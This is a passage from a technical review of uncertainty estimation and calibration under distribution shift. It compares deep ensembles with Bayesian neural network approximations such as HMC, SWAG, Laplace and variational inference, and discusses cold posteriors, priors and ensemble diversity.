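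*Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) instead fits one temperature on labelled data from several sources, which together are more likely to cover the new data. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) looks for a labelled dataset on which the network's confidences have nearly the same distribution as on the new data, and fits the temperature there. This works if equal confidence implies roughly equal accuracy, but that assumption can fail. In the results of Su and colleagues, unfamiliar subtypes lowered confidence much less than corruption did for the same loss of accuracy. A corrupted dataset with matching confidences would therefore have higher accuracy than the unfamiliar subtypes, and the temperature fitted on it would be too low for them.

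Other methods need no data from the new source and calculate a temperature for each input. *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, by Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), uses

$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b$$

where $q(x)$ is the fraction of held-out predictions whose confidence is no higher than that of the new prediction, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers fitted by NLL. The least confident predictions get the highest temperatures. Chakraborty and colleagues report lower calibration error than other post-hoc methods on a range of datasets, including corrupted images.

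They argue that the method is robust because a shift often changes the size of the confidences but preserves their order. The formula only partly supports this argument. It ranks each new prediction against the original held-out data, so a shift that lowers every confidence also lowers every rank and raises every temperature. The higher temperatures help when accuracy has fallen too. But many mistakes on unfamiliar subtypes are confident, and the method does not help with these because their high rank gives them a temperature close to $b$, the lowest possible.

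## Do Bayesian neural networks beat deep ensembles?

In the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, deep ensembles usually performed better under distribution shift than Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference. Both of those methods only roughly approximate a Bayesian neural network, so the result may not apply to more accurate Bayesian inference. In later experiments with a far more accurate approximation of the posterior, the Bayesian network predicted better than an ensemble on ordinary test data but worse on corrupted data. It also required too much computation to be practical.

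### Four approximations of the posterior

The posterior over a network's weights has many separate peaks, called modes, and each is a region of weights that fit the training data well. Ordinary training climbs one of them. If the loss is the NLL plus weight decay, it equals minus the logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant, for a prior in which every weight is normally distributed around zero with variance $\sigma^2$:

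$$-\log p(w \mid D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

A deep ensemble trained with weight decay is therefore a collection of peaks, as McAfee and Barnes point out. It covers several modes, but with only one point in each. The next four methods are designed to capture more of the distribution.

**Variational inference** replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. It adjusts the means and variances to bring $q$ as close as possible to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the same as maximizing

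$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] - D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

The first term is higher when networks drawn from $q$ fit the data, and the second penalizes $q$ for differing from the prior. The method must learn two numbers per weight instead of one, and it normally covers a single mode.

**The Laplace approximation** takes a trained network and fits a normal distribution centered on its weights. The more sharply the log posterior curves there, the narrower the distribution. With a single weight, if the second derivative of the negative log posterior is 4, the variance is 1/4. With millions of weights, the matrix of second derivatives is too large to store, so users often apply the method to the last layer only.

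**SWAG** (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) continues training at a constant learning rate, which keeps the weights moving around a good solution. It records the weights at regular intervals and fits a normal distribution to them.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** draws samples from the posterior itself. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is lowest where the posterior is highest. HMC gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion for a set time, records the position and pushes again. An accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulation. If the algorithm runs long enough, the recorded positions follow the true posterior. The drawback is that every step of the simulation needs the gradient of the loss over the whole training set.

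### An accurate posterior at enormous cost

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on modern networks as a reference for judging methods that need less compute. They did not propose it for practical use. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 simulation steps. Three independent chains produced 290 samples each, and the researchers discarded the first 50 from each chain, leaving 720 networks. The three chains took about 61 million passes through the training images in total, compared with 500 for a single ordinary network and 25,000 for an ensemble of 50. The computation ran on 512 of Google's machine-learning chips.

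The table shows each method's accuracy on ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with accuracy on corrupted images averaged over all corruption types and strengths. The last column shows how often each method predicted the same class as HMC on ordinary images. The HMC entry in that column shows how often one chain agreed with the other two. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is a sampler that adds noise to ordinary training steps and needs less compute than HMC.

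| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |

On ordinary images, HMC was more accurate than the ensemble and had a better NLL. The same was true on CIFAR-100 and on a set of film reviews. So Bayesian networks had lost partly because of the approximations. But on CIFAR-10, the ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated, and HMC was somewhat underconfident.

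Low confidence was also a slightly better sign of an unfamiliar input with HMC than with the ensemble. HMC gave a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image higher confidence than a randomly chosen house number 88% of the time, and the ensemble did so 85% of the time. A method designed to detect unfamiliar inputs reached 99%.

Langevin dynamics beat the ensemble on both ordinary and corrupted images, which makes it the more practical Bayesian success. One chain needed 10,000 passes through the data, fewer than the ensemble's 25,000. However, each chain stored 900 networks, and averaging all their predictions takes far more computation than using an ensemble of 50.

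The comparison also left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image. Izmailov and colleagues switched it off for every method because it does not fit easily into the formula for the posterior, but a user of deep ensembles has no reason to train without it.

### Why the accurate posterior failed on corrupted images

HMC lost 19 percentage points of accuracy on the corrupted images, and the ensemble lost 11.5. On one corruption, full-strength pixelation, HMC was 44% accurate, against 69% for a single ordinary network. A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), traced much of the problem to weights that have no effect on the training data.

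The simplest case comes from MNIST, where the corner pixels are black, with intensity zero, in every image. The network multiplies each corner pixel by a weight $w_k$, and the result is zero whatever the weight. The likelihood therefore depends only on the remaining weights $v$. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of them, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w_k, v \mid D) \propto p(D \mid v)\,p(v)\,p(w_k)$$

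The factor for $w_k$ doesn't depend on the data, so the posterior of $w_k$ is the same as its prior. Each network that HMC samples therefore has a random value of $w_k$, which does no harm until a corner pixel becomes nonzero.

Suppose a network has 64 such pixels, its prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.5, and fog raises all 64 pixels to an intensity of 0.5. Each unit in the first layer then receives an extra input with a standard deviation of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{64} = 2$. Averaging over many networks does not cancel the effect of these inputs, even though they are as often negative as positive, because a typical unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. A unit that would otherwise receive and output zero now outputs about 0.8 on average.

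Ordinary training avoids this because weight decay pushes weights that don't help fit the data towards zero. The corner pixels therefore don't affect the predictions of a trained network, or of an ensemble of them, even when they light up. Without weight decay, these weights would keep their random starting values, and the corner pixels could affect the predictions.

Pixels that never vary are one case of a wider problem. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in the training data, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior. When noise makes the pixels differ, the random difference between the weights also affects the predictions. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for any fixed linear relationship among the inputs or, in convolutional networks, within small patches of the image. This helps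 explain why their Bayesian networks did badly on noise but comparatively well on rotated or sheared digits, which mostly preserve such relationships.

They tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST images in chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least hurt the Bayesian network but hardly affected an ordinary one. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust. In the most extreme results with natural-looking corruptions, one version of the Bayesian network fell to chance accuracy on brightened and foggy digits, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90%.

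The remedy they propose is a different prior for the first layer:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The prior allows large weights only in directions where the inputs vary. A fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 became competitive with deep ensembles under shift when they used this prior. It did not help much with a convolutional network on MNIST, and the Bayesian network was still worse than a single ordinary one on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

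Bayesian neural networks therefore need a different prior to do better on corrupted data. Poor approximation of the posterior does not explain the ensembles' advantage there. Dropout, SWAG and Langevin dynamics stay close to trained solutions, so they keep some of the protection that weight decay provides, whereas a more accurate sampler loses it. With the usual prior, a better sampler can make the predictions worse.

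### Cold posteriors

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had found that Bayesian networks predicted worse than a single ordinary network even without any shift. They used a cheaper sampler than HMC, and their checks suggested that it was accurate. Predictions improved greatly when they replaced the posterior with a sharpened version:

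$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

The number $T$ is also called a temperature, but it differs from the one in temperature scaling. In a cold posterior, $T$ changes how much each possible set of weights counts in the average, and a value below 1 shifts the average towards the best-fitting networks. If one set of weights is twice as probable as another at $T = 1$, it is $2^{10} = 1024$ times as probable at $T = 0.1$. Setting $T = 0.1$ amounts to counting every training example ten times and changing the prior to match. As $T$ approaches zero, only the most probable sets of weights count in the average.

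On CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL were much better at temperatures below 0.1 than at 1, and even at 0.0001 the average beat a single ordinary network. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that several earlier papers had used temperatures below 1, two of them by accident, and they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T = 1$. They questioned the value of approximating the true posterior more accurately if that posterior predicts badly.

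Izmailov and colleagues disputed the finding. In their HMC runs on film reviews, $T = 1$ gave better accuracy and NLL than any other temperature they tried. They also reran the earlier study's code, and the effect disappeared when they turned off data augmentation. Altered copies of an image provide some extra evidence that the standard formula leaves out, and lowering the temperature roughly accounts for it.

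Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, offer another explanation. They argue that the usual priors greatly overestimate the label noise in carefully curated datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR. As a result, a Bayesian neural network gives each label too little weight. Lowering the temperature better expresses the belief that labelling the same images again would add little information.

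According to both explanations, and to the work on corrupted images, the problem lies in the assumptions that go into Bayes' rule. A method that tunes $T$ on validation data may still predict well, but this is no longer evidence for the original posterior. Cold posteriors also don't reliably help under distribution shift. In the follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues, a cold posterior helped with some kinds of noise, hurt with some other corruptions and made little difference on average.

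### Medical images and other realistic tasks

HMC takes too much computation for large networks, so comparisons on realistic tasks use approximations that need less. Some of these comparisons test the detection of diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), by Filos and colleagues, set up a test in which a network examines photographs of retinas and the cases with the most uncertain predictions go to an expert. Filos and colleagues also warn that small regression datasets, like the ten in the first experiments on deep ensembles, lead researchers to methods that do not suit large applications. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), by Band and colleagues, introduced a wider suite of tasks designed with expert guidance, including tests on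 shifted data.

Referral measures how well uncertainty ranks the cases, not whether the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a network misreads 100 of 1,000 scans and refers 200 of them. If it picked the 200 scans at random, about 80 mistakes would remain among the other 800 scans, and accuracy on those 800 would still be about 90%. If the 200 most uncertain scans include 60 of the mistakes, only 40 remain and accuracy rises to 95%.

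Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, note that Filos and colleagues had improved on the accuracy of a deep ensemble by combining several Monte Carlo dropout networks. Their own study covers a wider range of problems, using six datasets with shifts that arose in real applications:

- satellite images of African regions, for estimating wealth
- photographs of 182 animal species from cameras in new places
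- satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, taken in different years
- images of cells that had received one of 1,139 genetic treatments, from new experimental batches
- online comments, some of them toxic, that mention various demographic groups
- product reviews by new reviewers

The researchers compared ordinary networks with Laplace, SWAG, dropout and several kinds of variational inference, and built ensembles of each. The networks started from pretrained weights on every task except the wealth task.

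On the three image classification tasks, every kind of ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than any method that covered a single mode, even though the ensemble members started from the same pretrained network and initially differed only in their last layers. Making the members Bayesian added only a small gain. On the wealth task, a deep ensemble's predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the true values in urban or rural areas, whichever was worse. The best method on the benchmark's public leaderboard reached 0.53, but the results varied too much for the differences in accuracy to be meaningful.

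Ensembling reduced overconfidence on nearly all the image tasks. This did not necessarily improve calibration, because ensembles of networks that were already fairly well calibrated tended to be underconfident.

The results were different on the two text tasks, for which the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Ensembles were no more accurate than single models and hardly ever better calibrated. Variational inference on the last layer was the most accurate method by a large margin, but it was no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning and was significantly more overconfident on the product reviews. SWAG had the best calibration overall, although it was underconfident on the reviews.

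Seligmann and colleagues suspect that ensembles did not improve on the text tasks because their members started so close together that they all ended up in the same mode. This cannot fully explain the failure, since ensembles on the image tasks also shared a starting point and did improve. The researchers think the text tasks and the model design matter too. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that model. Training time is an unlikely cause, because the researchers made 84,000 updates on the toxic comments and 97,000 on the animal photographs, where ensembles worked.

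They also compared each method's predictions on CIFAR-10 with the HMC samples from 2021. Single networks with SWAG, dropout or a newer form of variational inference came closer to HMC than a deep ensemble did. Izmailov and colleagues had found ensembles closer to HMC than standard variational inference, so whether an ensemble is closer than a single-network approximation depends on the approximation. Closeness to HMC was a poor predictor of performance on the shifted image tasks, where deep ensembles generally beat the same single-network methods. The HMC reference is itself open to doubt because its separate chains disagreed on the predicted class for 6% of ordinary images and 14% of corrupted ones. Critics have argued from such disagreement that the samples do not represent the true posterior faithfully.

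### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

A deep ensemble covers several modes with one point each, while SWAG and Laplace describe the area around a single mode, so combining an ensemble with either method should in theory beat using one alone. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, sentiment classification of short texts, and regression of molecular energies.

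The researchers trained each type of network 30 times and used the same trained networks for every method. Plain ensembles averaged the networks' predictions directly. Bayesian ensembles first fitted a distribution around each network, using SWAG, last-layer Laplace, or a version of Laplace in which a further model refines the distribution's shape. A fifth method kept only the centre of each SWAG distribution. The table shows each method's average rank by NLL, where 1 is best.

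| Method | 1 member | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Centres of SWAG distributions | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Refined last-layer Laplace | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

With one or two members, SWAG was the best choice and a plain network or ensemble the worst. With ten or more, the plain ensemble had the best average rank, and also the best for ECE. Average ranks do not show how large the differences were, and some Bayesian ensembles stayed slightly ahead of the plain ensemble on the molecular data.

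Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Drawing more than 200 samples from each distribution brought no further improvement, and when the members were allowed to have unequal weights, the weights still came out almost exactly equal. Narrowing the distributions around the members did help. For ensembles of five or ten on CIFAR-10, moderately narrowed SWAG distributions beat both the full-width version and the plain ensemble.

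This is probably because the researchers had tuned each distribution to make a single network as good as possible. Each member's predictions then already have about the right amount of uncertainty, and averaging them adds more, which can make the ensemble underconfident. Tuning the members together might avoid this.

Bayesian ensembles were still slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but large Bayesian ensembles had a worse NLL on ordinary data than large plain ones. In most of these experiments, SWAG also stored about 100 extra copies of the weights for every member, and the same memory would hold a far larger plain ensemble. Last-layer Laplace is more attractive for a user with room for only one or two networks, because it adds little memory.

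### Are deep ensembles themselves Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average effectively. In their view, the defining feature of the Bayesian approach is averaging over many sets of weights instead of choosing one. Under the usual priors, most of the posterior should lie near weights that fit the data well, so independently trained networks can stand in for samples from it. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) says that ensembles "have been mistaken as competing approaches to Bayesian methods".

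The main objection is that a plain ensemble does not converge to the Bayesian average as it grows. Suppose the posterior has two modes, one with 90% of the probability and the other with 10%. Networks from the first give an event a probability of 0.9, and those from the second give it 0.2. The Bayesian prediction is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$. If training ends in each mode half the time, the ensemble's prediction approaches 0.55 as members are added. Nothing in training makes the networks reach the modes in proportion to their posterior probability, and each network sits at a peak, so the ensemble also omits the variation around it.

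*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021), by D'Angelo and Fortuin, addresses this by training the members together with an extra term that pushes them apart. Researchers have applied such terms to the weights, the internal features, the gradients with respect to the input and the predictions, as *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) describes. Wild and colleagues later studied an idealized version of ensemble training and also concluded that, with a fixed prior, ensembles are Bayesian only if the members train jointly and the objective includes a term for diversity.

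These corrections have brought little practical benefit. McAfee and Barnes summarize both groups' results as showing that even methods with guaranteed convergence do not beat plain ensembles. In tests by Seligmann and colleagues, a method that pushes the members' weights apart was better calibrated than a deep ensemble on the wealth task. On the image classification tasks it did no better than a single network, perhaps because it pushed the members away from a good pretrained solution.

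Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion by changing the prior. Empirical Bayes is a family of methods that learn the prior from the data instead of fixing it in advance. A common rule is to choose the prior $\pi$ with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the average likelihood of the data over weights drawn from that prior:

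$$p_\pi(D) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi}\bigl[p(D \mid w)\bigr] \le \max_w\, p(D \mid w)$$

The average likelihood under a prior cannot exceed the maximum likelihood, and it equals the maximum only if the prior puts all its probability on weights that fit the data best. If every member of an ensemble reaches that maximum, a prior with equal probability on each member is therefore optimal. Because every member has the same likelihood, the posterior is the same as this prior, and averaging the members' predictions gives the exact Bayesian prediction.

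For example, if three networks have likelihoods of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, a uniform prior gives a marginal likelihood of about 0.017. Moving all the prior probability to the first two, half to each, raises the marginal likelihood to 0.02, the highest possible value. Because those two networks have equal likelihoods, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged at one half each.

The proof is correct under its assumptions, which include an unrestricted prior, but it cannot show why five networks give better uncertainty estimates than one. A prior that puts all its probability on one of the best-fitting networks has the same marginal likelihood, so by this standard a single network is also exactly Bayesian. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not identify the best of the many optimal priors, and that such priors may be too strong because updating on the data does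 not change them. Networks trained with weight decay also do not maximize the likelihood alone.

The result does not contradict Wild and colleagues, because they fix the prior before training. Whether ensembles count as Bayesian depends on whether the prior may be learned and whether an approximation must become exact in the limit. For someone choosing a method, this classification does not change an ensemble's predictions or the compute it needs.

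The answer affects what researchers should try to improve. Izmailov and colleagues argued that the success of ensembles was a reason to seek closer approximations to the Bayesian ideal. Their results on ordinary test data support this, but their results on corrupted data show that a closer approximation can be worse when the prior is unsuitable. The empirical Bayes view instead suggests learning a richer prior, or one less extreme than a few isolated points.

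### The case for further Bayesian work

*Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, a position paper by Papamarkou and colleagues (2024), defends the wider research programme. One reason to continue it is that some alternatives have been more accurate than plain ensembles. Langevin dynamics was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 on both clean and corrupted data, and variational inference was more accurate where ensembles of fine-tuned language models gained nothing. These results make it hard to conclude that ensembling is the only practical way to represent uncertainty about a network's weights.

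Another reason is that a Bayesian treatment of the last layer, unlike a full ensemble, adds little to the memory and computation that a single network needs. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty, but they also rate some methods that use a single network and a single pass as top-tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Those methods measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation, rather than how much several networks disagree.

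Izmailov and colleagues found that a Bayesian network trained on very few examples can do worse than an ordinary one, even when the test data are not deliberately shifted. A small training set leaves more combinations of inputs that never vary, and the weights attached to those combinations keep their prior values. This can offset the benefit of prior knowledge, which should be greatest when data are scarce.

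## Where does an ensemble's advantage come from, and can one larger network match it?

Deep ensembles are usually thought to work because networks trained from different random initializations fit the training data equally well but make different predictions elsewhere. Later experiments confirmed that the predictions differ, but cast doubt on how much this disagreement adds beyond what a better single network can offer.

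### How different are the members?

Fort and colleagues compared networks trained from separate random starts with networks taken from around a single solution. They got the second kind by saving copies of one network during training and by sampling new weights near its final ones. They sampled in four ways that resemble common approximations of the posterior: along random directions, with dropout, and from two kinds of normal distribution.

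The distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to how much their predictions differ, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. The researchers therefore measured both the angle between the weights and the fraction of test images on which two networks predicted different classes. They also mapped the predictions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together in a picture. Networks from around one solution formed a single cluster, even when their weights were far apart, and networks trained from separate starting points formed separate clusters.

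Disagreement alone proves little, because adding random noise to a network's weights increases both disagreement and errors. Fort and colleagues therefore divided disagreement by the error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. None of the four sampling methods produced as much disagreement as training networks from different random starting weights without losing accuracy. The separately trained networks also disagreed the most on unfamiliar images of house numbers.

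But separate starts do not make the members' mistakes independent. Zaidi and colleagues measured the same ratio at 0.77 for a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10. At that ratio, two networks with a 10% error rate would disagree on 7.7% of the images, compared with about 19% if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. An ensemble with varied architectures reached 0.95. When Zaidi and colleagues trained five architectures from 20 starts each, the predictions clustered by architecture, so random starts reach only some of the functions that fit the data.

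An ensemble can also get much of the benefit without separate solutions. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) built ensembles whose members all lay in one connected low-loss region. These did worse than ordinary ensembles, but the gap shrank when distillation, which trains one network to imitate the predictions of others, brought in knowledge from other regions. A single region therefore contains good weights for an ensemble, but ordinary training there does not find them.

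### A single network with the same performance

Comparing an ensemble with one of its members cannot isolate the effect of disagreement among the members, because the ensemble is also more accurate. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) examines whether ensembles still have an advantage over single networks that perform equally well on ordinary data.

They gathered 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10, covering 32 architectures, and 78 trained on ImageNet. For the ensembles they chose ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, trained each from five random starts, and averaged four of the five networks at a time. They tested everything on three kinds of shifted data:

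- new test sets collected by the original procedure
- CINIC-10, which has the classes of CIFAR-10 but takes many of its photographs from ImageNet
- artificially corrupted images

Earlier work had found that a single network's accuracy on ordinary images closely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. Researchers call a model "effectively robust" if it does better on shifted data than this relationship predicts. Suppose single networks with 94% accuracy on the original test set reach 80% on a shifted one, and those with 95% reach 82%. An ensemble that raises accuracy on the original set from 94% to 95% would then be effectively robust only if it exceeded 82% on the shifted one.

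Abe and colleagues found that ensembles did no better on shifted data than their performance on ordinary data predicted. They fitted one line relating the two for single networks and another for ensembles, and the coefficients differed by at most 1%. The results were similar for NLL and the Brier score. A network's ECE on ordinary data was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted data, so they compared calibration using a more predictable version based on squared gaps. By that measure, ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar calibration on ordinary data. The findings also held for ensembles of mixed architectures and for Monte Carlo dropout. The ensembles of Zaidi and colleagues may still beat standard deep ensembles on shifted data, as long as they show a matching improvement on ordinary data.

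These trends describe networks without post-hoc calibration. Temperature scaling can give a weak network the same calibration error as an ensemble on ordinary data, but in the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, the scaled network's calibration worsened faster than the ensemble's under distribution shift. To match an ensemble, a single network has to make better predictions, not just adjust its confidence.

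### Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Ensemble members disagree more on shifted data. This could be a sign of ignorance, but Abe and colleagues pointed out that each member also becomes less confident on such data, and unsure networks tend to disagree. To separate the two effects, they used the variance-based split, which divides the ensemble's total uncertainty into the members' average uncertainty and the variance of their probabilities.

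In the earlier example, both networks label a clear photograph "cat", but one labels a blurred photograph "cat" and the other "dog", each time with a confidence of 0.9. The networks' average uncertainty is 0.18 for both photographs, but the variance between their predictions is 0 for the clear one and 0.32 for the blurred one. If unfamiliar inputs made the members of an ensemble disagree this confidently, shifted images would show more variance than ordinary images with the same average uncertainty.

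Abe and colleagues made this comparison for all 13 architectures, with five networks in each ensemble. At equal average uncertainty, the difference in disagreement between ordinary and shifted images was either only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The extra disagreement under shift therefore came from images on which each member was less certain, and a single network would also have been less confident on those images. Exact Bayesian inference on a simpler problem did show more variance on shifted data after the same adjustment, so the adjustment does not always remove the difference.

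The researchers also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of the same depth. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. The ensemble's per-image improvements over one ResNet-18 correlated with the wide network's at 0.81 on the original images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as highly as between two ensembles with matching performance. Since an ensemble's expected improvement in Brier score equals the variance of its members' predictions, disagreement between members indicated which images a larger network would do better on.

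All the shifted images in these tests belonged to classes the networks had learned, so the results do not rule out that disagreement helps with inputs from unseen classes, such as letters shown to a network trained on digits.

### Why doubling the width did not help

In the 2019 benchmark, doubling the width of single networks brought no improvement under medium or strong shift. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that a larger network can match an ensemble, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether a fixed increase in size improved a network, while Abe and colleagues tested whether a large network that already matched an ensemble on ordinary data also matched it under shift.

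The amounts of extra capacity also differed. The ensembles in the 2019 benchmark had ten times as many weights as one network, whereas doubling the width of a layer only roughly quadruples its weights, because it doubles both the inputs and the outputs. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) describes the WideResNet in the later comparison as four times as wide as a ResNet-18. That would give it about 16 times as many weights as one ResNet-18, and about four times as many as the whole ensemble.

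Both results can therefore be true. A single network that performs as well as an ensemble on ordinary data probably does so on shifted data too, but making a network somewhat wider does not guarantee that it will perform as well as the ensemble on ordinary data. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to do this is not always straightforward, and they still call ensembling a reliable way to improve a model.

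### A theory of very wide models

Dern and colleagues studied a simplified network in which ensembling and widening have nearly the same effect. Cunningham and Pleiss had also worked on the 2022 experiments, which the theory was meant to explain. In their random-feature model, the first layer keeps its random starting weights, and training fits only the output weights. With $D$ random features $\phi(\omega_i, x)$, the prediction is

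$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \phi(\omega_i, x)\,\theta_i$$

Each model has more features than training examples, so many choices of the output weights $\theta$ fit the data exactly, and training picks the smallest. The main theorem is that the average of infinitely many of these models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

In a small example of this effect, the training data consist of one input with a target of 1. Half of all possible features equal 1 on both the training input and a test input, and the other half equal 2 on the training input and 0 on the test input. A model with two features predicts 1, 0.2 or 0 for the test input, depending on which two it draws.

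| Features per model | Average prediction of infinitely many models |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| Infinitely many | 0.20 |

The average of models with only ten features is already close to the prediction of the infinitely wide model. Dern and colleagues state that the two are exactly equal, but in this example they are only approximately equal when the models are narrow, so it seems safer to read the theorem as a result about wide models. With a small penalty on large weights, the equality in the theorem becomes approximate, and the possible difference grows in proportion to the penalty.

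The theory also predicts that, on a limited budget, neither an ensemble nor a single larger model has a clear advantage. Averaging $M$ models divides the variance of their predictions by $M$, and giving one model $M$ times as many features reduces its variance by about the same factor. Dern and colleagues checked this with small neural networks trained on 12,000 examples of house prices. At equal numbers of parameters, ensembles and single networks had nearly the same error.

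If the average model is the infinitely wide one, the members' variance measures how far a model's prediction would be expected to move if the model became much wider. That is not the same as uncertainty due to a lack of data. The two are related in one special case, where the features follow a normal distribution. The variance is then

$$\text{Var}\,[h(x)] = \frac{c\, s^2(x)}{D - N - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $c$ depends only on the training data and the type of feature, and $s^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process. Inputs with more Bayesian uncertainty do produce more disagreement here. But with 100 training examples, increasing the number of features from 301 to 2,101 cuts the variance by a factor of ten, although nobody has collected any new data. The amount of disagreement is therefore not a measure of ignorance, even where the ranking of inputs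 is correct.

With more realistic features, the ranking can also be wrong. In an experiment with six training points and 200 features of a kind common in neural networks, the ensemble's variance and the Gaussian process's variance had clearly different shapes. The theory also leaves out the fact that real networks learn their features during training, so it supports the experiments of Abe and colleagues but doesn't prove that their results hold for every network.

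### Disagreement shrinks in large models

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins by dividing a large set of trained networks into groups, averaging the predictions within each group and measuring disagreement between the groups. This disagreement approaches zero as the groups grow. If the probability of a class has a standard deviation of 0.2 across single networks, the standard deviation is 0.1 across groups of four and 0.05 across groups of 16. The networks are as uncertain as before, but averaging within each group hides their disagreement.

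Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew from one network to 12, disagreement between them on images of house numbers shrank and became slightly less useful for distinguishing these images from familiar ones. This drop in detection performance was about as large as the gap between the best detection methods and simple ones that use confidence or entropy. This is some evidence that disagreement between single networks carries useful information when images come from new classes, a case that Abe and colleagues had not tested.

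A wide network may itself act as an ensemble, because each layer adds up the outputs of many units. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, then repeated the experiment with increasingly wide members. As the members widened, they disagreed less on digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy hardly changed. Ensembles with wider members were nevertheless slightly better at distinguishing clothing from digits. The drop in disagreement did not hurt detection, because detection depends on how the images rank relative to one another. Fellaji and Pennerath had found a similar drop in disagreement on CIFAR-10, but there detection became much worse.

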